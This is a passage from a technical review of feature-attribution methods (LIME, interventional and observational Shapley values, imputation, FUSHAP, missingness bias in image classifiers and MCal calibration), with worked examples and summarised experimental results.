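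But participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. People who tossed a coin for every candidate would have average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers were not a problem. But the coin-toss figures match their results so closely that this measure gives no evidence that the chart helped.

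### Explanation quality in different groups

A missing variable might also make explanations worse for some groups than for others. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this with LIME in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. They removed a relevant variable from a model's training data and measured the fidelity gap, the difference between two groups in how often LIME's predictions matched the model's. Unlike in the bail study, the model itself lacked the variable, so LIME could still include every feature the model used.

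They first simulated 20,000 people. When the omitted variable had a moderate effect on the outcome, a neural network's fidelity gap was 0.27 percentage points without the variable and 0.13 with it. When they tripled the effect, the gap rose to 1.55 points without the variable but was only 0.09 with it. For logistic regression, the gap stayed below 0.1 points in all these cases.

The gap was much larger when the omitted variable was the group itself. In one simulation, a feature made the outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other. The gap was 27.6 points for a neural network that was not given each person's group, and 5.9 points for one that was. The first network could have inferred the group from the other features, which partly revealed it. Its output would then have been a complicated function of those features, and LIME's linear surrogate may have reproduced that function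 poorly.

Real data gave the opposite result from the simulations. Mhasawade and colleagues trained networks on census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000, and compared LIME's fidelity for men and women. Removing nationality reduced the gap from 8.3 to 7.0 points, and removing gender reduced it from 7.8 to 6.7. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the omitted-variable findings as consistent with the simulations. The census network was already 13 points more accurate for women than for men, whereas accuracy for the two simulated groups differed by only 0.1 points. Such differences between men and women may have affected the fidelity gap more than the omitted variable did.

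## Shapley values when a feature is excluded or unrecorded

SHAP's attributions, unlike LIME's weights, add up to a known total. If an explanation leaves out a feature that the model uses, the remaining attributions should not add up to that total, so a reader could notice the omission by checking the sum. How well this check works depends on how SHAP treats absent features, which researchers disagree about.

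### Averaging a feature's contribution over all orderings

Suppose we learn an applicant's features one at a time and update our estimate of the model's output after each one. The change in the estimate is the contribution of the feature we have just learned. It depends on what we already knew, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orderings. With $d$ features,

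$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{R}\bigl[v(S_i^R\cup\{i\})-v(S_i^R)\bigr].$$

Here $R$ is an ordering of the features, $S_i^R$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$ in $R$, and $v(S)$ is the estimated output when we know only the features in $S$.

In every ordering, the estimate starts at the model's average output and ends at its actual output for this applicant. The contributions therefore add up to the difference, a property that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls efficiency:

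$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The definition leaves open how to estimate the output when some features are unknown. The interventional version draws the absent features from the data without regard to the known ones. The observational version, also called conditional, draws them from the records of people who share the known values:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],\qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S],$$

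where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. If we know only that an applicant has a high income, the interventional version combines that income with the debts of applicants at every income level, while the observational version uses only the debts of other high earners. The two agree when the features are independent.

### A worked example with one feature excluded

The model is again $f=2x_1+x_2$. The inputs are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The applicant has $x_1=x_2=1$. The model's output for this applicant is 3 and its average output is 0, so the attributions should add up to 3.

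| Features we know | Interventional estimate | Observational estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 2 | 2.5 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

In the observational column, knowing that $x_1=1$ raises the expected value of $x_2$ from 0 to 0.5, so the estimate is 2.5 instead of 2. With interventional values, $x_1$ contributes 2 and $x_2$ contributes 1 in both possible orderings. With observational values, $x_1$ contributes 2.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for an average of 1.75, and $x_2$ gets 1.25. The correlation has moved some of the credit from $x_1$, which has the larger weight, to $x_2$.

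When $x_2$ is excluded from the explanation, the interventional version still gives $x_1$ a value of 2, which is correct, and leaves a shortfall of 1. The observational version gives $x_1$ a value of 2.5, the same as the weight of the least-squares surrogate without $x_2$. The shortfall is only 0.5 because half of the missing contribution is counted in the value for $x_1$.

The observational version shrinks the gap on average but widens it for some applicants. For an applicant with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, the output is 1. Without $x_2$, the interventional value is too high by 1 and the observational value by 1.5. Over all applicants, the average squared gap is 1 for the interventional version and $1-0.5^2=0.75$ for the observational one. At a correlation of 0.9, the observational average would fall to 0.19, but the value for $x_1$ would be 2.9 instead of 2 for the original applicant. A stronger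 correlation therefore makes the attribution error larger and also harder to detect, because the average gap is smaller.

Even the interventional version keeps the right value only if the features do not interact. In the earlier product example, $f=x_1x_2$ with balanced inputs, each feature gets a value of 0.5 for an applicant with $x_1=x_2=1$, but excluding $x_2$ lowers the value of $x_1$ to 0. The total is then 1 too low, so a reader can at least tell that the explanation is incomplete.

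The reader also needs to know which average output the Shapley values are measured from. Software could hold $x_2$ at the applicant's own value of 1 and vary only $x_1$. In the additive example, $x_1$ again gets 2, but the average output is 1 instead of 0. The average and the Shapley value of $x_1$ add up exactly to the model's output, but the contribution of $x_2$ is included in the average, where few readers would look for it.

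### Body mass index, loans and genes

The observational version can also credit a feature that the model does not use. If the model were $f=2x_1$, with the same correlation and applicant, $x_2$ would get 0.5 and $x_1$ would drop from 2 to 1.5, because learning $x_2$ first gives some information about $x_1$.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a US health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict who would die within five years. The model did not use body mass index, so its interventional value was zero. For the four features in the model, the observational values were similar to the interventional ones. When they added body mass index to the observational explanation, it appeared important and the other features became relatively less so, although the model and its predictions had not changed. They suggest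 using this effect to find out whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded, but acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could also do this.

They then compared the two versions on two tasks. The more useful attributions in the LendingClub experiment described earlier were the interventional ones, a result that was almost certain in advance. For a linear model, the interventional value is

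$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average. This is exactly how much the model's score (here, the log-odds of default) falls when an applicant changes the feature to its average, which is what the experiment measured.

The observational version did better on the other task. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise. They trained a Lasso model to predict the response and ranked the genes by their average attribution. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. The Lasso tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest, so the interventional version assigns zero attribution to a gene that affects the response if the model uses a correlated gene instead.

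But replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads weight across correlated features, fixed most of this problem. The interventional values then did about as well as the observational values had with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the observational values took six hours on a laptop. Both experiments used linear models, so it is unclear how far the results extend to more complex ones.

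### The dispute over the two versions

According to Sarpong and Commey, Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum argue that the observational version confuses association with causation. Janzing and his colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland prefer the observational version for risk management. They object that the interventional version tests the model on combinations of values that never occur, which can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions.

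*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) finds serious faults in both. It shows that observational values change when someone adds a redundant feature to the explanation. If we add an exact copy of $x_2$ in the worked example, the value of $x_1$ falls from 1.75 to 1.5, and $x_2$ and its copy get 0.75 each. The value of $x_1$ was 2.5 when $x_2$ was excluded, so it has now had three different values for the same applicant and the same model outputs. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits could therefore disagree if only one of them includes a feature that duplicates a sensitive one.

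The interventional version has the opposite weakness. If $x_3$ is a copy of $x_2$, the model $2x_1+3x_2-2x_3$ gives the same output as $2x_1+x_2$ for every real person. Its interventional values are 2, 3 and −2, which correctly describe the formula but suggest that $x_2$ and $x_3$ have opposing effects, even though they are always equal. Developers can also exploit the unrealistic inputs that SHAP generates. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave fairly on these inputs, so the explanation looks harmless.

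Christopher Frye and others proposed a compromise that uses only the orderings in which causes come before their effects. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, $x_1$ always comes first and gets 2.5, whether or not the explanation includes $x_2$. But if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, $x_1$ gets 1 when the explanation includes $x_2$ and 2.5 when it doesn't. The method therefore protects against missing effects but not missing causes. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the method is sensitive to what the analyst already knows about causes.

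Researchers do not even agree on which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) calls the interventional version dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says that the observational one "has become standard". Part of the confusion comes from Lundberg and Lee, who defined SHAP by the observational formula but approximated it with the interventional one. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), Gnasso notes that recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional version. He considers the dispute unsettled and argues that the two versions answer different questions.

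In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) take a similar view of feature importance in general, starting from what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. If a model never reads an applicant's ethnicity, ethnicity is irrelevant by one test, but it may fail another because the model's predictions can still be correlated with it. The interventional version of Shapley values fits the first test, and the observational version is closer to the second.

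There is a stronger case for using the interventional version to explain what a model does. It gives no credit to features the model doesn't use, and it hides less of the gap left by missing features. It is also easier to calculate, because the observational version requires estimating how the absent features depend on every possible set of known ones. Its main drawback is that it uses unrealistic inputs, which matter most for flexible models that behave unpredictably outside their training data.

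### Filling in unrecorded values

So far, the model has had every feature and only the explanation has lacked one. When the applicant's record has a gap, the bank may have to fill it, which statisticians call imputation, before the model can produce an output.

Imputation can make the sum check useless. Suppose the bank never recorded $x_2$ for the applicant in the example and fills in the average, 0. The model's output becomes 2, and the interventional values are 2 and 0. They still add up because the filled-in value has changed both the output and the explanation. If the bank instead fills in 0.5, the value predicted from $x_1$, the output is 2.5 and the attributions are 2 and 0.5. This is a better estimate of the true output, but the explanation attributes 0.5 to a value of $x_2$ that nobody observed.

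Filling in the average can also distort the output of more complicated models. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (Khosravi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this method gives the model's expected output if the model is linear and the features are independent, but not for logistic regression. Suppose a logistic regression model would predict a probability of either 50% or 98%, with equal chances, depending on a missing value. The expected prediction is 74%. The log-odds are 0 and about 4, so filling in the average value gives log-odds of about 2, or a prediction of about 88%.

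Gaps in the training data change the model itself. Suppose the bank fits a linear model to an outcome equal to $2x_1+x_2$, but half of the values of $x_2$ are missing at random and the bank replaces them with the average. With plenty of data, least squares gives weights of 2.29 and 0.86 instead of 2 and 1. The weight of $x_1$ rises as more values of $x_2$ go missing, reaching 2.5 when all of them are. Replacing each gap with half of $x_1$, the value the correlation predicts, would restore the correct weights.

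Vo and colleagues measured such effects on four datasets by deleting between 20% and 80% of the values at random. On the two regression tasks, they filled the gaps with six methods, fitted a linear model and compared its Shapley values with those of one trained on the complete data. They also trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and accepts records with gaps. The table shows the average squared errors for house prices in California with 20% of the values missing.

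| How the gaps were handled | Prediction error | Error in Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| missForest (random forests) | 0.174 | 0.061 |
| XGBoost, gaps left unfilled | 0.223 | 0.354 |
| DIMV (regression assuming normal distributions) | 0.239 | 0.054 |
| MICE (repeated regressions) | 0.239 | 0.077 |
| Average of the feature | 0.254 | 0.175 |
| SOFT-IMPUTE (matrix completion) | 0.263 | 0.096 |
| GAIN (neural networks) | 0.317 | 0.217 |

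DIMV and MICE led to equally good predictions, but the error in the Shapley values was 43% larger with MICE. Filling in averages led to only slightly worse predictions than DIMV, but the error in the Shapley values was more than three times as large. Latitude was the most important feature with complete data, but median income came first with every other method at this missing rate.

Attribution error mostly grew gradually as more values went missing. For handwritten digits, missForest had the lowest error, which rose from 0.005 to 0.011, 0.024 and 0.041 as the share of missing pixels increased from 20% to 80%. It also filled in the missing pixels most accurately at every missing rate, so accurate imputation and accurate attribution do not always conflict.

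Vo and colleagues conclude that using XGBoost without filling in missing values seriously harms explanations. Their California results are weak evidence for this, because they compared XGBoost with a linear model, and the two would have different Shapley values even with complete data. The error was 0.354 with 20% of the values missing and 0.346 with 80% missing, so the missing values probably caused little of it. For diabetes data, though, the error rose from 0.063 to 0.224 over the same range, which suggests that missing values contributed to it.

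### A version of LIME for records with gaps

If a model accepts missing values but the explanation method does not, filling them in before running LIME produces an explanation of a different record from the one the model received. *Handling Missing Values in Local Post-hoc Explainability* (Cinquini, Giannotti and colleagues, 2023) introduces LIMEMV to avoid this. LIMEMV generates neighbours that also have missing values, fills in some of those values so that the share missing resembles that in the data, and passes the neighbours to the model. The surrogate is a small decision tree instead of a linear model, because a tree can handle missing values. The explanation can therefore assign importance to a feature whose value is missing.

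Cinquini and colleagues tested LIMEMV on seven complete datasets. They deleted values from some of the most important features and trained XGBoost with and without the gaps. For each record, they measured how similar the two explanations were by the cosine between their lists of attributions, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. LIMEMV had the highest similarity on three of the seven datasets. On census data, the version of LIMEMV that fills gaps from similar records scored 0.77, compared with 0.47 for the best combination of imputation and ordinary LIME. On the FICO credit data, the same version scored 0.49, while LIME after MICE scored 0.73.

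LIMEMV had a clearer advantage for features without gaps, since their importance changed least under it on all seven datasets. Its tree may partly explain this, because it gives most features an importance of zero, and a feature that stays at zero counts as unchanged. LIMEMV was also slow, taking about nine seconds per explanation on the census data instead of a twentieth of a second.

The fidelity scores barely reflected how unstable the attributions were. On the FICO data, LIME's fidelity was 0.82 when gaps were filled with averages and 0.84 when they were filled with MICE, but the similarity scores were 0.34 and 0.73. The gaps changed the XGBoost model as well as the explanation, so some of the instability may correctly reflect a different model.

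Both this study and that of Vo and colleagues deleted values completely at random. But a loan applicant might leave the income box empty because her income is low. The gap is then informative, and an average is a particularly bad guess.

### Hospitals and sensors that record different features

Sometimes a whole institution does not record a feature. One hospital may run a memory test that another never uses, so pooling their data leaves large blocks of missing values. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, propose FUSHAP, a method that uses such data without filling in the missing values. It estimates how much each feature improves a model's accuracy across a population, and does not explain individual predictions. Its Shapley values are interventional, though Li and colleagues say the approach would also work with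 observational ones.

FUSHAP needs one site, possibly small, that records every feature and the outcome. It also needs a larger sample from the target population with every feature but no outcomes. The other sites record outcomes but lack some features.

1. Estimate the Shapley values from the complete site alone, giving more weight to records that resemble the target population.
2. Calculate how much each complete record pulls the estimate up or down.
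3. Fit a regression that predicts this pull from the outcome and the features that another site does record.
4. Compare the average predicted pull at the two sites. If the few complete records happen to be unusual, the larger site will reveal it.
5. Drop any site whose average differs by more than chance would explain, and use the remaining differences to correct the estimate.

In symbols, the corrected estimate is

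$$\hat\phi=\tilde\phi+\sum_r\delta_r\bigl(\bar\tau_r^{\text{site}}-\bar\tau_r^{\text{complete}}\bigr),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the estimate from step 1, the two $\bar\tau_r$ are the average predicted pulls for site $r$, and the weight $\delta_r$ is larger when the site's data predict the pull well.

Li and colleagues first tested FUSHAP on simulated data with ten features. The complete site had 300 records. Three other sites had 2,000 records each, and each lacked two different features. The target sample had 5,000 records. The features' averages and spread differed slightly between sites. The table shows the squared error of the Shapley values, summed over the features and averaged over 100 repetitions, for three models of increasing complexity.

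| Method | Linear | With interactions | Non-polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete site only | 0.175 | 0.550 | 0.061 |
| Complete site, reweighted | 0.092 | 0.109 | 0.025 |
| Gaps filled with averages | 0.118 | 0.129 | 0.062 |
| Gaps filled by MICE | 0.120 | 0.130 | 0.062 |
| Only features that every site records | 2.492 | 3.336 | 0.374 |
| FUSHAP | 0.052 | 0.065 | 0.020 |

Imputation had up to 3.1 times the error of FUSHAP. It was more accurate than the unweighted complete site for the first two models, but reweighting the 300 complete records was more accurate than imputation for all three. Imputation's results were stable but consistently wrong. In a linear model, filling in a missing feature with its average does not improve the prediction, so the feature looks unimportant at any site that does this.

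Dropping every feature that any site lacked was by far the worst approach. For the linear model, this removed the six most important features. The resulting error of 2.49 is almost exactly what one would get by setting their importance to zero and estimating the other four perfectly.

Li and colleagues take the similar results for averages and MICE as a sign that changing the imputation method does not remove the bias. But the simulated features were independent within each site, so MICE could not predict a missing feature from the others. On the real data, they reported results only for imputation with averages. A better method might therefore do well where features are correlated, as DIMV did for Vo and colleagues.

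The clinical test used records of 17,200 people from Alzheimer's research centres in the United States. Four models predicted scores on a test of mental function from nine features, such as age, weight and a rating of language ability. For three of the four models, imputation produced a larger error than using 300 complete records alone. For a neural network, the errors were 21.5 with imputation, 7.1 with the complete records and 1.8 with FUSHAP. However, Li and colleagues divided the patients into sites at random and deleted three features from each site, so the sites differed only by chance.

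Their air-quality test was more realistic in this respect because it used actual monitoring stations in and around Beijing, though they again deleted the features themselves. FUSHAP had the lowest error for all four models, and here imputation was better than using only the one complete station. For the linear model, the errors (in thousandths) were 5.8 for FUSHAP, 12.1 for imputation and 42.7 for the complete station alone.

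FUSHAP assumes that people who match on certain recorded features have the same distribution of outcomes and other features at every site. The check in step 5 is meant to catch violations. In a simulation where one site's outcomes followed different weights, the check detected a small difference 82% of the time and larger ones every time. Without the check, a badly mismatched site made FUSHAP less accurate than using the complete site alone. The method also became unreliable when the complete site had only 100 records. Because FUSHAP relies on the complete site for information about each feature, it cannot estimate the importance of a feature that no site records.

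## Image classifiers shown pictures with patches removed

An explanation of an image classifier can cover every part of the picture and still be wrong because of how the method measures each part's importance. LIME, for example, paints patches grey and fits its weights to the resulting changes in the output. Most developers train classifiers only on complete pictures, so the output may change because of the grey square itself, whatever it covers. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this distortion missingness bias.

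A small calculation shows how it gets into an explanation. Let $z_i$ be 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is blank. Suppose that the content of the patch adds $w_i$ to the score of the predicted class, and that a blank in the same place lowers the score by a further $c_i$. Then

$$f(z)=a+\sum_i w_iz_i-\sum_i c_i(1-z_i)=\Bigl(a-\sum_i c_i\Bigr)+\sum_i(w_i+c_i)\,z_i.$$

LIME would give each patch the weight $w_i+c_i$ and match the model perfectly. If all the $c_i$ are equal, the ranking of the patches stays correct. But suppose one patch has $w=0.3$ and $c=0.1$, while another has $w=0.05$ and $c=0.5$. LIME would give them weights of 0.40 and 0.55, ranking the patch with almost no relevant content higher even though the fidelity score would be perfect.

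### Ways to remove a feature

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods all work by removing features and recording the effect on the model. The methods differ in how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they examine (such as its prediction or its error), and how they combine the results into a score for each feature. The table lists the main ways to remove features. $S$ is the set of remaining features, $\bar S$ is the set of removed features, and $r$ is a fixed replacement for the removed features.

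| What replaces the removed features | Output the method uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed value, such as black, grey or the average | $f(x_S,r_{\bar S})$ | LIME for images |
| A blurred version of the same region | $f$ of the partly blurred picture | Meaningful Perturbations |
| Values from the data, ignoring the visible features | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$ | KernelSHAP |
| Values from the data that fit the visible features | $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ | SAGE |
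| A filling that a generative model invents | $f(x_S,\tilde x_{\bar S})$ | FIDO-CA |
| Zeros, after training the model with such gaps | $f(x_S,0)$ | INVASE |
| Nothing, because each set of features has its own model | $f_S(x_S)$ | The 2009 version of IME |

Covert and colleagues consider a feature fully removed only if the model's output no longer depends on its value. Blurring fails this test because a large object, such as a mountain, remains recognizable. Painting a patch black passes because the hidden content can no longer affect the output, although the black square itself still can.

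### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues measured this influence on two classifiers of similar size, which they trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, and ViT-S is a vision transformer with 22 million. The training photographs were altered only by random cropping and mirroring, so none contained blanks.

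They divided each of 10,000 test images into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. They painted the removed patches black for the ResNet and deleted them from the input for the transformer. The order of removal was random, most salient first, or least salient first, based on a map of which regions most affected a standard ResNet-50.

Both classifiers correctly identified a flatworm in one test image. With some patches missing, the ResNet classified the image as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were removed. A grid of black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the network was probably responding to the pattern of blanks. The transformer still classified the image as a flatworm in two of the three cases and as a sea slug in the other.

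The same thing happened across the whole test set. After Jain and colleagues had blacked out a random half of each image, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The transformer's predictions remained spread roughly evenly over all classes. An even spread alone proves little, since random guessing would also produce one, but two further measures agreed with it:

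- The ResNet soon changed its prediction even when the least salient patches went first. The transformer usually kept its prediction after losing large parts of the image.
- When a prediction did change, Jain and colleagues measured how closely the old and new classes were related in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. With a quarter of the image gone, the ResNet's new answers were mostly irrelevant to the picture, while the transformer's were still related to its original ones.

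A prediction can stay the same when patches are removed and still be wrong. The transformer classified a schooner as a catamaran both in the complete picture and with patches missing. For explaining the model, stability matters rather than correctness, because users also want the model's mistakes explained.

The ResNet behaved similarly whether Jain and colleagues filled the missing patches with the average colour of ImageNet, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring the patches instead reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, partly because some of their content was still visible. Very large patches also caused less bias than small ones. Three other convolutional networks and a ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes had the same problem.

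In a test closer to practical use, the researchers removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether each classifier's list of the other objects stayed the same. The transformer's lists changed less than the ResNet's. Some changes may be legitimate, though, because a person holding an object is good evidence about what the object is.

### Why a transformer can leave patches out

A convolutional network slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so a removed patch must be filled with some value, such as black, and the network processes the filled area like any other part of the picture. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers compare the tokens with each other and accept any number of them, so one can delete a token before those layers without filling the gap, and the other tokens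 keep their correct positions.

When Jain and colleagues also painted patches black for the transformer, instead of dropping tokens, it was more biased than before but still much less biased than the ResNet. The architecture or the training must therefore account for part of the difference between the two models.

The transformer was never trained on inputs of 100 tokens either, so dropping tokens could introduce its own bias. To check this, Jain and colleagues trained new versions of both models with a random half of the patches missing from each image. As patches were removed, the retrained ResNet kept its predictions much longer than the original did. The retrained transformer behaved almost like the original, which suggests that the original already handled missing tokens well.

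Convolutional networks can also be adapted through layer masking, which suppresses the influence of the removed region inside the network and greatly reduces the bias (Balasubramanian, 2023, *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*). The same paper points out that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class, even if the filling is perfectly neutral. For example, cutting out a bird along its outline leaves a bird-shaped hole. Data augmentation during training did not reliably stop networks from using this clue.

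### What happens to LIME and to the test of its explanations

To see how the bias affects explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 perturbed copies of each image and eight fill colours, including black, white and red. They compared the highest-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the lists overlapped barely more than random lists would. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, so a user who switched from black to white could get a largely different explanation of the same prediction.

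Some of this disagreement could be sampling noise, because 1,000 samples are not many for estimating 196 weights. A second run with the same colour would have measured that noise. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly only because dropping a token involves no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they were correct.

Researchers often judge an explanation by removing the $k$ patches it ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. If the ranking is right, the prediction should change after only a few removals. Jain and colleagues ran this top-$k$ test on each model with four rankings: one from the model's own explanation, one from a model with the same architecture but a different random seed, one from a model with the other architecture, and a random one.

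All four rankings of the patches changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate, because removing even random patches was enough to change them. The transformer's predictions changed fastest when patches were removed according to its own explanation, and next fastest with the explanation from an otherwise identical transformer trained with a different seed. The ResNet's explanation and the random ranking had little effect on the transformer. When the ResNet was trained with missing patches, its predictions also changed fastest with its own explanation.

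The test removes patches in the same biased way as LIME, so it could not distinguish good explanations of the ResNet from random ones, and the ResNet's failure does not prove that its explanations were random. The transformer's success shows that LIME predicted the effect of dropping tokens, but both the explanation and the test depend on the assumption that dropping a token is a fair way to remove what the patch contains.

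### Correcting the outputs after training

Retraining a large model is expensive, and many users cannot change the model at all. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a much cheaper correction called MCal. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only its logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. If $z$ is the list of logits for an incomplete input, the corrected scores are

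$$R(z)=Wz+b.$$

To find $W$ and $b$, one removes random features from each input in a set and adjusts the correction so that the corrected scores predict the class the model chose for the complete input. With four classes, there are only 20 numbers to learn. The fitting problem is convex, so the optimization cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution. Because the bias depends on how much is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of features removed.

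They tested MCal on eight medical datasets. Three contained images, which they classified with a vision transformer, two contained exam questions for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and three contained tables for XGBoost. They measured missingness bias by how far removing features changed the overall frequencies of the predicted classes:

$$\text{bias}=\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of incomplete ones. A value of 0 means that the frequencies are the same. The table gives averages over different amounts of missing input.

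| Dataset | Original model | Retrained | Built-in handling of gaps | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (patient records) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
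| Breast cancer measurements | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven datasets, and retraining was better only on the brain scans. Accuracy on incomplete inputs stayed the same or improved. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs rather than a deep flaw in what the model has learned.

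The results in the column for built-in handling are less favourable to transformers than the ImageNet results. For images, built-in handling means a vision transformer that ignores the missing patches, much as in Jain and colleagues' experiments. This was slightly worse than painting patches black on brain scans, and only a little better on the other two image datasets. On two of the tabular datasets, XGBoost's own treatment of missing values more than doubled the bias. A model that accepts incomplete inputs therefore does not necessarily handle them neutrally.

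MCal outperformed retraining partly because it used a separate correction for each share of missing features, while a single retrained model had to handle all of them. When MCal used a single correction for every share, it usually did worse than retraining.

The measure of bias is also questionable, because predicted class frequencies should sometimes change when parts of an image are removed. Suppose that 60% of complete scans show a tumour and the scans are then covered entirely. The most accurate guess is "tumour" every time, which gives a bias of $\log(1/0.6)\approx0.51$. A model that guessed "tumour" at random 60% of the time would have a bias of 0 but be right less often. Some of what the table counts as bias may therefore be a reasonable response to having less information. But this can't justify every error, such as when a transformer changed its diagnosis from "tumour" to "healthy"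 after irrelevant parts of the scan were removed and the tumour was still visible.

Evidence that MCal improves explanations is more limited. On the brain scans, Sridhar and colleagues kept only the patches that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and measured how much confidence the model lost. It lost less with MCal, which they take as a sign of more accurate rankings. But MCal trains the outputs to recover the original prediction from incomplete images, so confidence might fall less even with a random ranking. Removing the highest-ranked patches also changed the corrected model's output less than the uncorrected model's. Sridhar and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness, but one might expect more accurate rankings to produce a larger change. Repeating the test with random rankings, as Jain and colleagues did, would help show whether the explanations improved or the model just reacts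 less to any removal.

MCal also needs access to the logits, which some companies do not provide. It can overfit when there are many classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, $W$ and $b$ would contain about a million numbers. Sridhar and colleagues suggest adjusting each class score separately in such cases, which would reduce the total to 2,000, but their tests did not include ImageNet.

In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that models' probabilities become unreliable under the perturbations that explanation methods use, and proved that this makes explanations worse. Their method, ReCalX, corrects the confidence of the predictions, while MCal targets the drift towards particular classes.

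### Robustness to changes in the model and the image

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, provide a theory of how the choice of removal affects attributions. They ask how much the attributions can change if one slightly alters the model or the input. For two models $f$ and $f'$ and an input with $d$ features, they prove that the lists of Shapley values $\phi$ satisfy

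$$\lVert\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\rVert\le 2\sqrt d\,\max|f-f'|.$$

The removal method determines which inputs the maximum covers. If the replacement values fit the visible features (conditional removal, as in observational Shapley values), the maximum covers only realistic inputs. With 196 patches, two models whose outputs never differ by more than 0.01 on realistic images have attributions that differ by at most $28\times0.01=0.28$ in total length. If the method uses a fixed colour or ignores the visible features, the maximum covers all possible inputs. Two classifiers could agree on every real photograph and still receive very different attributions, for example because one of them classifies images with blacked-out patches as crosswords.

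Conditional removal has a disadvantage when the input changes. If $L$ limits how steeply the model's output can change, Lin and colleagues show that

$$\lVert\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\rVert\le 2\sqrt d\,(L+2BM)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible size of the output, and $M$ limits how quickly the likely values of the removed features change with the visible ones. The other two kinds of removal have no $2BM$ term. For two standardized, normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues' formula gives $M=0.58$ at a correlation of 0.5 and $M=5.0$ at 0.99. With $L=B=1$, the factor in brackets is 1 without correlation, 2.2 at a correlation of 0.5 and 11 at 0.99. Neighbouring pixels are often highly correlated, so a small change to a picture could greatly change its conditional attributions.

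These are upper limits, and actual changes may be much smaller. The theory also assumes that one can calculate the conditional averages exactly, which is unrealistic for photographs. In experiments with simple artificial data, conditional removal was indeed more robust to changes in the model. Training neural networks with weight decay, which keeps the weights small, made attributions more stable when the input changed.

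### Can any removal be natural?

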